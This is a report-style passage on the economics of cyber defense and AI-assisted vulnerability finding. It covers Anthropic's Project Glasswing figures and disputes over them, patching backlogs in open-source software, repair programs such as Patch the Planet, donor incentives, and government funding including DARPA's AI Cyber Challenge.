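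The time an organization takes to repair known flaws is a better sign of its protection than whether it has bought a security tool, but averages can hide the slowest organizations. Suppose two groups of a hundred hospitals each take ten days on average to install a patch, and attackers need five days to learn to exploit the flaw. In the first group, every hospital takes ten days, so each is exposed for five days, or 500 hospital-days in total. In the second, ninety hospitals take two days and are never exposed, but the other ten take 82 days. Attackers have eleven weeks to find those ten, whose exposure adds up to 770 hospital-days.

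Attackers are also getting faster. Surnow reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A repair time that was adequate a few years ago may now be far too long. But installing every patch immediately is risky, because an untested patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner calls patch speed a vanity metric and recommends deciding how long each system can safely remain exposed. Good data would therefore include how long systems were open to attack and any outages that hurried repairs caused.

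Losses to third parties are the hardest to measure and the most relevant to underinvestment. Surnow puts Equifax's short-term costs at $221.5 million and its legal settlements at $575–700 million, a total of about $6 for each person whose records the attackers stole. This excludes the $1 billion or more that Equifax had to spend on better security, because that money bought protection. If the theft did the average victim less than $6 of harm, counting money, time and worry, Equifax paid more than the harm it had passed on, but if the harm was $60, it paid only about a tenth.

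In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the split of losses between the firm and outsiders determined how far the firm's chance of a breach exceeded the best level. A researcher who knew that split for hospital or utility breaches could estimate the excess without sales figures for AI tools.

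## Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software

Sales figures for security tools are little help in judging the defense of open-source software, which nobody sells. Anyone may use, copy and change it, so banks, hospitals and hobbyists often run the same programs, and few of them pay for the upkeep. Open-source software is therefore the clearest test of whether AI can correct underinvestment in defense. The evidence is also unusually good, because since April 2026 AI companies have searched open-source code for flaws on a huge scale and published counts of the flaws they found and the flaws maintainers fixed.

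### The path of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that runs in billions of devices. One of its jobs is to check certificates, the digital documents with which websites prove their identity. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit, or working attack, that could forge certificates. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw.

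A flaw like this goes through six steps, and different people pay for them:

| Step | What it takes | Who usually pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A capable model and computing power | The AI company | Nobody is safer yet |
| Confirmation | An expert who reproduces the flaw and judges its severity | The AI company, or the maintainer if the report arrives unchecked | The maintainer, who sees fewer false alarms |
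| Report | A clear private explanation | The AI company | The maintainer, who can start on a repair before attackers hear of the flaw |
| Patch | Knowledge of the code, and tests that the repair breaks nothing else | The maintainer, often in unpaid hours | Nobody until the release |
| Release | A new version and usually a public warning | The maintainer | Users who install it quickly, though attackers can also study it |
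| Installation | Testing and sometimes downtime | Every product maker and user | Those users, and the people whose data and money they hold |

An AI company can pay once to find, confirm and report a flaw for everyone who uses the software. A single patch also benefits every user, but it is harder for a sponsor to buy because few people know the code well enough to change it safely. wolfSSL has an advantage over many projects because the company that develops it sells licenses and support. In a volunteer project, someone has to do the same work in their spare time.

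Installation is the hardest step to fund centrally. The maker of a security camera, for example, has to build the new version of wolfSSL into its own software, and then each owner has to update the camera.

### Project Glasswing's record

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start before attackers had comparable models. About 50 organizations received access to Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. In June Anthropic offered places to about 150 more organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

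Besides its $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash. Of this, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), two security programs at the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard. The latest figures come from Anthropic's November update (2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers of reports, projects and patches for May, and *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (eWeek, 2026) gives the number of confirmed flaws for the same month.

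| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is anything the model flags as a possible flaw, and a confirmed flaw is one that human reviewers have judged to be real. Coopersmith pointed out that when Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed", it means that it has told the maintainers, not necessarily that the flaw is public. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone straight from Anthropic to the maintainers without outside review. Some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

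The May update also reported that Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those, judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and severe as the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing candidates, the estimate is too high.

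### Why repairs lag behind reports

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic had probably not counted some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded.

The November figures provide a check on the first reason. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, and more than five months later it knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all of those patches fixed flaws in the May reports, about 60% of those reports still had no known patch. Recent reporting therefore can't explain most of the gap, unless Anthropic later removed many of the May reports as duplicates or doesn't know about a large number of patches.

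By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%. They seem to patch the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 14% of the reported flaws of high or critical severity and 2% of the rest. Some of the unpatched flaws may never need a patch, for example if the flawed code can't be reached in normal use.

But reports are arriving much faster than patches. Between May and November, Anthropic's counts rose by about 149 reports and 23 patches a week. The number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share of reports with a patch doubled. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog if no new reports came in.

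Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The details of a flaw are due to become public 90 days after it is reported, even if it has not been repaired. Suppose a maintainer can repair two flaws a week and receives 60 reports at once. After 90 days, the maintainer has repaired about 26, and the details of the other 34 are due to become public while users are still exposed. Holding back some of the reports would keep those flaws secret for longer, but it would also give an attacker with a similar model more time to find them independently. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

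Anthropic reported that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it would leave out those that take longest to patch.

Businesses with their own developers have moved much faster. They used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for business customers, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Anthropic says this is because these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. The comparison is rough, because the flaws and the number of people working on them differed. Still, the businesses used a less capable model than Mythos Preview, so better AI can't be the reason they repaired more.

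### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, but gave no comparison to support this. If he is right about that, more companies can produce long lists of flaws, and maintainers will have more reports to deal with.

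Anthropic says it withholds the details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would endanger the software's users. It instead publishes a hash of each finding's full description, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the text. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the description is correct.

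Outsiders can judge whether a finding is correct only once its details are public, and in the early months few details were. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic had published details of only 27 of the 1,611 findings in its public ledger. The security company VulnCheck found it odd that the ledger left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicized at the launch. The November dashboard includes that flaw and many others.

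VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity returned to the ledger in late August and found that it showed only 202 patched flaws, while the dashboard listed 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). He also found that Claude had overstated the flaws' severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. In 18 cases, the flaw had a patch before Anthropic reported it.

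Anthropic has since conceded part of the complaint about counting. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reports, fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings.

Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger at the time listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate, more than it listed as fixed. His doubts about false positives are harder to assess, because a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm. Anthropic also marks a finding as withdrawn when somebody already knew about the flaw, or when an edit to the description gives it a new fingerprint.

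On the other hand, Anthropic's rate includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. It measures how often reviewers thought the model was right, which is higher than the share of reports that are useful to a maintainer. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience than the average suggests. According to Garrity's summary, Mythos reported five flaws in curl, of which three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. If each finding independently had a 90% chance of being real, a result this bad would happen about once in 2,200 tries. Either curl is unusual or Stenberg applied a stricter test than Anthropic's reviewers.

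Curl may well be unusual because it has so few flaws left. Suppose a scan raises three false alarms in any project of a given size. In a project with 30 real flaws, if the scan finds them all, 9% of its reports are false. In a project with only one, 75% are. Unless scanners' error rates improve, their reports will become less reliable as software gets safer, and maintainers who have already fixed most of their flaws will have less reason than others to read them.

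Curl used to pay people who found flaws, but it ended the scheme after AI-generated reports from strangers overwhelmed its reviewers. The Cloud Security Alliance worries that good reports will wait behind bad ones, so that AI could end up making open-source software less secure. Maintainers' attention is a common-pool resource, which economists expect people to overuse.

### Programs that help with repair

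OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026. The program sends engineers to check the AI's findings and write patches with the maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists labor, software access and usage credits as the support projects receive, but does not give a dollar budget. A selected project gets a week of an engineer's time and six months of ChatGPT Pro.

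In Patch the Planet's first week, engineers working on 19 projects submitted 64 sets of changes, and maintainers accepted 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and approved fixes for eight reported flaws within hours. A later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Patch the Planet had patches for 679 of these issues, and maintainers had accepted 472.

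That is 23% of the issues, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because projects have to apply to Patch the Planet, and those whose maintainers have no spare time may not apply. The acceptance rate for patches is more informative. Maintainers had already accepted 70% of the patches written for them, which suggests that many welcome a finished repair. But two-thirds of the issues still had no patch, even with professional engineers working on them.

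Trail of Bits concluded that the expensive part of security work now comes after a flaw is found, in confirming it, rating its severity correctly, and writing a patch that the maintainer will accept. It also found that models rate every flaw as critical unless someone tells them what matters to the project, and that documents written by the maintainers were the best way to correct this.

The Apache Software Foundation tried this on a larger scale. In August 2026, it scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5, after 75 of its project committees had prepared threat models, which describe what a program is meant to protect and what it leaves to its users. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI didn't waste effort on known design choices. Each finding also came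 with a draft patch. The maintainers' knowledge made the AI cheaper to use and more accurate, but they first had to spend time writing it down.

Alpha-Omega gives money instead of model access, paying for security audits and for engineers who work inside open-source projects. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That month seven organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage.

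One of these grants supported Drupal, a program for building websites. Alpha-Omega reports that Drupal handled 256 security advisories from AI-assisted work in five months, or about 12 a week. It might have handled some without the grant, but a few volunteers would probably have struggled to keep up that pace. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. He stressed that overworked maintainers need people to help them sort through the reports.

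Some important packages have no maintainer. The Linux Foundation and a group of companies set up Akrites to coordinate repairs and to act as maintainer of last resort for such packages. On a security mailing list, Yves-Alexis (2026) quoted an angry complaint that the foundation would take over people's projects instead of paying them after 20 years without pay, and asked where Akrites had said so. Under its terms, Akrites takes over only code that nobody is actively maintaining. The complaint about pay is stronger, because some former maintainers might have stayed if they had been paid.

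Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which opened on October 8, 2026, addresses a different delay, the wait for human review. By then Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join the scanner get the model's reports immediately, without human review. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, the scans are free and recur periodically, and each report includes a demonstration of the flaw and suggestions for a patch. Anthropic's November dashboard doesn't show the scanner's results separately.

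The scanner speeds up reporting by moving the work of confirming flaws from Anthropic to the maintainer. This tradeoff suits a project with paid staff better than a maintainer who is already behind. Anthropic seems to recognize this, since its *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Established projects with many users are also the most likely to meet the scanner's entry requirements, so a small, neglected library may not qualify even if other software depends on it.

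### Whether AI removes the shortage

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Repair has not kept up, so for most open-source code the shortage is now in reviewing and fixing flaws. According to Anthropic's figures, candidates wait first for human reviewers, who had checked only 17% of them by November, and then for maintainers.

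In the earlier library example, a $500,000 repair saved each of a thousand firms $2,000. Suppose $400,000 of that cost went to finding the flaws and $100,000 to checking and fixing them. If AI made finding them free, the total would fall by 80%, but the remaining $100,000 would still be 50 times what any single firm would gain, so no firm would save enough to justify paying for the repair alone.

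The repairs may not cost much by AI companies' standards. If an experienced developer spent 20 hours at $100 an hour on each of the 4,458 reports that had no known patch in November, the total would be about $9 million. Even if the true cost were five times that, it would be less than half of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. But credits pay for computing, and a maintainer can't use them to take time off from another job. More money also wouldn't quickly produce people who understand an old and neglected library.

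AI could still shrink this second shortage. Apache's scans came with draft patches, and maintainers have accepted most of the patches that Trail of Bits wrote with AI assistance. If drafts become reliable enough to need only a quick check, a volunteer could fix many more flaws in the same time. Donors, governments or the businesses that use the code would still have to pay for the checking.

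## Defensive AI given away by AI companies and foundations

In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help defend water systems, power grids and local governments, ten times what Anthropic had committed in credits to Project Glasswing five months earlier. Private donors can have good reasons to pay for a public good, unlike the thousand firms in the library example, which each wait for someone else to pay. Those reasons largely determine how much donors give and to whom.

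### Why a company would pay for other people's protection

The economist Mancur Olson gave one reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some groups have a member with so much at stake that it gains even if it pays for the whole good alone. The large firm in the library example is such a member, since it would fund the whole repair itself. AI companies also rely on open-source libraries, so they have a stake of this kind.

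Olson also argued that such a member buys too little. Suppose an AI company bears 5 cents of every dollar of harm from attacks on shared software. It will spend another dollar on defense only if that prevents at least $20 of harm, although society would gain from any dollar that prevented more than $1. Smaller members tend to contribute little or nothing.

Gifts can also win customers. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes Glasswing as a way to tie more than 200 institutions to Anthropic's models and tools while the company prepares to go public. OpenAI's cybersecurity grants began as a $1 million program to promote and measure AI-powered defense. According to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, OpenAI refocused the program in February 2026 on large-scale deployment of its own models and committed $10 million in credits for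 using them.

Companies may also hope to avoid regulation. In 2026 the US government imposed and then revoked export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A company that can cite hospitals its models protect has a better argument against such rules. This motive is plausible but hard to document, since companies have no reason to advertise it.

Jamie MacColl of RUSI, a British defense institute, said that big technology companies have long supported Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return (InternetUA, *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak*, 2026).

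### When one gift displaces another

*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models how donors react to one another. Each donor divides its money between a public good and its own purposes, and cares about the total amount of the good, whoever pays for it.

Suppose two AI companies each have $500 million to divide in this way, and each wants total spending on shared defense to equal

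(its own budget + what others give) / 3.

Each company then gives $100 million, for a total of $200 million. If a foundation adds $60 million, each company cuts its gift to $76 million, so the total rises by only $12 million. If a government instead raises the $60 million by taxing the companies $30 million each, they cut their gifts to $70 million and the total doesn't change. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved more generally that moving money among donors doesn't change the total, provided the same people keep giving and nobody loses more than they were giving.

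The result doesn't apply to defense that nobody was funding. If neither company was paying anyone to repair a town's water controls, a grant for that work wouldn't displace a gift. So another $60 million in credits for scanning popular libraries might mostly replace credits somebody else would have given, while money for people to check and install the repairs would more likely add to the total.

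Displacement is also weaker when donors care about their own gifts and not just the total, a motive the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". A company that wants a good reputation gets little from a rival's generosity, and may respond by giving more. OpenAI's $1 billion came after Anthropic's $100 million, which fits this pattern, although growing fear of AI-enabled attacks would explain it just as well. But donors who want recognition will prefer gifts that people notice, such as finding ten thousand new flaws, to less visible ones, such as paying someone's wages for a year.

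### What the givers have promised

OpenAI's billion pays for training, technical support, and subsidized use of Daybreak, the company's set of AI models and tools for cyber defense. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives a target of using the full billion within six months.

Anthropic's published sums are smaller. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. In August 2026 the company added the Defender Advantage Fund, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

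| Program | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidized model access, training, technical support | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants | Organizations in four fields, including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
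| Anthropic, state and local governments | Up to $15 million | Model credits, some hands-on support | Up to $100,000 for each smaller government |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Model credits | Open-source developers, to repair flaws and help secure critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | No sum announced | Models, on-site engineers, threat research | Security, consulting and equipment companies that serve operators |

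Anthropic's $15 million program could give 150 governments the full $100,000 each. MS-ISAC had about 18,500 members when membership was free. Split evenly among those members, OpenAI's $1 billion would come to about $54,000 each.

**Ukraine.** On September 23 OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reported that the company was pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) for the agreement. This is probably the same $1 billion that OpenAI committed globally three weeks earlier, when it said it would soon extend the program to partner countries. If so, Ukraine would receive only part of it.

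*'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that Ukraine's access is free and includes the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day. Dmytro Kushneruk, the country's consul general in San Francisco, said staff have to search thousands of log entries for the few that matter, and that the AI should help them do this faster without replacing them.

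Ukraine is therefore an unusual recipient because its defenders are experienced but short of time. They should get more out of each credit than a town with no security staff would. But MacColl noted that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google, so some of the new help may replace tools it already had.

**The OpenAI Foundation** is a nonprofit that holds shares in the OpenAI company. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The last area is mostly outside AI-enabled defense, and the total doesn't show how much goes to each.

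Zaremba's reasoning about cybersecurity closely follows the economics. Large companies can spend heavily to secure their own systems, so the foundation expects to concentrate on those with fewer resources. In biosecurity, it favors defenses that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Unlike model credits, grants can pay for these defenses and for wages. OpenAI's other gifts for public health take the usual form of free model access. Kindora's directory listing, *OpenAI Foundation — AI Resilience (funding pillar)*, describes free use of the GPT-Rosalind model for defensive work in the life sciences.

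On October 8, Anthropic (2026) announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program as part of its Cyber Mission, a "long-term commitment" that also includes the open-source scanner. The program concerns operational technology, meaning the controllers and industrial networks that run power plants, waterworks and railways. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explains that operators often can't switch these systems off to install a patch, so known flaws can stay open for years.

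The eleven founding partners include CrowdStrike, Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. They already work for the operators and know the equipment, so they are a sensible way to reach utilities that couldn't use a frontier model on their own. But Anthropic didn't specify whether the partners get free access or who pays for the computing (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*). Even if access is free, the partners are businesses and may keep some of the savings instead of charging utilities less. Sabin adds that it is unclear how the partners will test and install repairs without interrupting service.

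### What a dollar of credits costs the giver

Companies normally count the credits they give away at the price a customer would pay, so $1 billion in credits may cost a company less than $1 billion to provide. If each dollar's worth of model use cost OpenAI 40 cents to supply, $1 billion in credits would cost it $400 million if they were all used.

| Situation | Cost to OpenAI of $1 billion in free credits |
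|---|---|
| Spare computing power, and recipients would have bought nothing | $400 million |
| Spare computing power, but recipients would have bought $200 million worth | $520 million |
| Every credit takes computing power from a customer paying full price | $1 billion |

In the middle row, OpenAI loses $200 million in sales but would have spent $80 million to supply them, so the gift costs an extra $120 million.

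"Subsidized" may also mean that recipients pay something. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the size of the discount. If recipients paid half the list price for a billion dollars' worth of use, the gift would be only $500 million.

OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a separate offer, which waives a $15 monthly license fee per employee for American governments and halves their usage charges from October 2026 through December 2028. At list price, licenses for the roughly 23 million eligible public employees would total $9.3 billion over those 27 months. That figure may greatly overstate what the offer costs OpenAI, because a license nobody uses costs it almost nothing.

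The credits may be worth even less to the recipient. If a utility receives $100,000 in credits but has time to act on only a tenth of the findings, most of the gift is wasted.

Still, the low cost of credits is also a reason to welcome them. The company that bears 5% of the harm would stop giving cash once a dollar prevented less than $20 of harm. If a dollar's worth of scanning costs it only 40 cents, it would keep giving scanning until a dollar's worth prevented less than $8 of harm. AI companies are therefore likely to give more scanning than anyone else would, and much less of what they must buy at full price, such as a maintainer's time.

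### The August 2026 open letter

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organizations published an open letter calling for a global effort to strengthen cyber defenses. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with banks, card networks and security companies. They argued that AI opens a short "defenders' window" to find and repair old flaws before AI-enabled attacks become more common and sophisticated.

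*100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) describes a letter in which the companies asked governments to coordinate defense across borders, fund protection for essential services that lack staff or money, and impose consequences on attackers. They asked AI companies to provide responsible access to their models, along with funding, training and support, and to ensure that AI systems acting on their own remain traceable and accountable. They asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand better security in what it buys.

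An open letter doesn't bind its signatories, and many of them sell the products they want others to adopt. But OpenAI announced its billion a week later, so at least one signatory was serious about it. The companies best placed to give defensive AI away also asked for public money in the letter, and did not suggest that their gifts would be enough.

### Whether gifts can replace government

In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET argue against relying on companies. They argue that the federal government cut the resources of agencies such as CISA, and that AI companies filled the gap with programs like Glasswing and Patch the Planet. The companies get better public relations and safer software for their own use, so they have reason to invest, "but only to a certain extent". Their incentive is to limit liability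 and bad publicity rather than to secure the country.

Ji and Lohn add that many of the most urgent repairs have nothing to do with AI, such as checking that patches work and installing them on fragile systems that must run continuously. They also want the government to collect and share information about threats and to lead the response to attacks. Their priorities are to measure how exposed the country is, test how systems perform under attack, and shorten recovery times.

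The case for having AI companies provide this help is that they have the models, the people who understand them, and the ability to move quickly. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, plus technical help. OpenAI reports that teams developed patches and confirmed the fixes worked without interrupting water service. Anthropic started its program for state and local governments in June, and by October it had given models and technical support to more than half of the states. A government doing the same work would still have to get its frontier models from these companies.

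The government alternative in 2026 was also weaker than Ji and Lohn would like. CISA would normally lead the work on how a model like Mythos could help critical infrastructure, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration had slashed the agency's funding and staff and proposed further cuts. Utilities under attack need help before Congress could restore them.

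These advantages justify having companies do some of the work, but they don't justify letting companies decide how much gets done. Ji and Lohn are right about the limit, which is Olson's point about large members. They don't estimate where it lies, and a billion dollars suggests it may be higher than skeptics expected. Their argument is strongest for the tasks they want government to take on. Measuring the nation's exposure to attack would help everyone, but it would use few credits and win few customers, so companies have little reason to pay for it. Gifts can make the funding gap worse if officials see them as a reason not to restore public funding.

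### What happens when the giver changes

If recipients use OpenAI's billion on schedule, it will be gone by early March 2027. Short gifts like this are much better suited to clearing a backlog of flaws than to continuing defense, because repairs last after the gift ends, while a monitor protects a network only as long as somebody pays to run it. A water utility that spends its credits on a one-time search of old code keeps most of the benefit. If it replaces its night staff with an AI monitor instead, it will have to find the money when the credits run out or go unprotected at night.

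Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Ping Identity made a similar offer earlier through the *Critical Infrastructure Defense Project*, which gave American hospitals and utilities free security in response to increased cyber threats. Emergency help can be valuable, but it is a poor basis for a utility's budget.

A company's finances can change quickly. Anthropic can easily afford its present gifts, since the $100 million it committed to Glasswing is about 0.15% of the $65 billion it raised in one funding round. But credits become more expensive to give when computing power is scarce, which may happen just when attackers are also using AI heavily. Future shareholders may also ask what return the gifts bring.

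The OpenAI Foundation is still partly exposed to this risk because its wealth depends on the company's success. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* put its stake at $130 billion in December 2025. The foundation has committed $25 billion, or 19% of that stake, to curing diseases and AI resilience. If the shares lost half their value, the commitment would equal 38% of the stake. When the Associated Press (2025) covered the commitment, OpenAI hadn't said how quickly it would pay out the money. Bret Taylor later wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its programs over the next year.

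A funder's change in strategy can help or hurt defenders. Zaremba's later list of AI resilience areas included cybersecurity, which wasn't on Taylor's initial list. Defenders gained from that change, but they had no more say in it than they would have in a cut.

Access can also end for reasons the giver doesn't control. The export controls on Mythos and Fable were brief, but new ones could cut off foreign recipients. In early 2026, the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain security risk, and a federal court later put the label on hold. A hospital that relies on one company's model could lose its defenses because of a dispute it has no part in.

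Government money can also end, as it did for MS-ISAC's members in 2025. Recipients can protect themselves somewhat by keeping what would still be useful with a different AI model, such as their test suites and threat models like those Apache's committees wrote. A donor could help by promising a year's notice before ending free access, so that a town has time to include the cost in its next budget.

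## Government funding for defensive AI

Governments can pay for defenses that neither customers nor donors will fund, because they can tax the people who benefit. In the library example, a government could tax each of the thousand firms $500 and buy the repair that none of them would fund alone. But officials would still have to pick a library worth repairing and persuade people to install the new version.

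### What public money can buy that customers do not

Repairs to open-source code are an obvious candidate for government funding, since nobody sells the code. The case for funding tools for poorly funded operators is less obvious, because many companies already sell security tools. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains why the market underserves these operators. Startups prefer to sell to large corporations that buy many licenses, while hospitals and small utilities are scattered and short of money. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. A tool that made this quick and safe might be worth far more to all hospitals together than it would cost to develop, and still attract no investors.

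Public money can also keep shared information open to everyone, as it did for MS-ISAC's members until 2025. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each known flaw a number, so that researchers, software makers and scanning tools worldwide can refer to it the same way. Energy Central reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pays the program's entire cost, and the article's author had heard estimates of $44 million to $57 million a year. Because the program had no other funder, it came within a day of closing in April 2025, when MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, warned that its contract was about to lapse. CISA kept the program going after an outcry.

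Some research has no single buyer either. A power company can test its own equipment, but it can't simulate an attack on the whole grid, and it would get only a small share of the benefit if it did. AIP's *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes a House bill from February 2026 that would give national laboratories and universities grants to build AI testbeds for such simulations.

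### Grants, prizes, research organizations and free services

Push funding, such as grants, pays for research as it is done. Pull funding promises to pay for a finished product, through prizes or through purchase guarantees, which matter more for medicines. A focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit with one engineering goal, usually relies on push funding. Governments can also give free tools or expert help directly to operators.

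| Method | What it rewards | Who loses if the work fails | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A convincing application, then steady work | The funder | The funder picks the wrong project, or pays for work that would have happened anyway |
| Prize | Reaching a stated target | The contestants | Teams build for the scoring rules, and nobody maintains the winning system |
| Focused research organization | Staying with one hard problem for years | The funder | The goal goes out of date, or the organization closes before people adopt its work |
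| Free tools or services | Operators' willingness to try them | Whoever supplies them | Operators lack the time to use them, or come to depend on one vendor |

A prize is attractive because the government needn't know in advance who is best. But it may draw too few entrants. If ten equally good teams compete for a single $4 million prize, each can expect to win $400,000 on average, so no sensible team will spend $1 million on its entry unless it has some other reason to take part.

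### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The main completed publicly funded experiment is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help.

DARPA dealt with the entry problem by paying in stages. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, and seven semifinal winners received $2 million each. In the final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The payments totaled $29.5 million, less than a third of which depended on the final result.

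For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted flaws in real programs so that it would know which flaws the systems should find. The seven competing systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to a patch at 45 minutes.

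The $152 covers running the systems, not the two years of work that went into building them. DARPA wanted tools that others could run cheaply afterwards, and it required the finalists to release their systems as open source, so the prize money bought a public good. The prize money would have been far too much to pay for 11 patches for real flaws alone.

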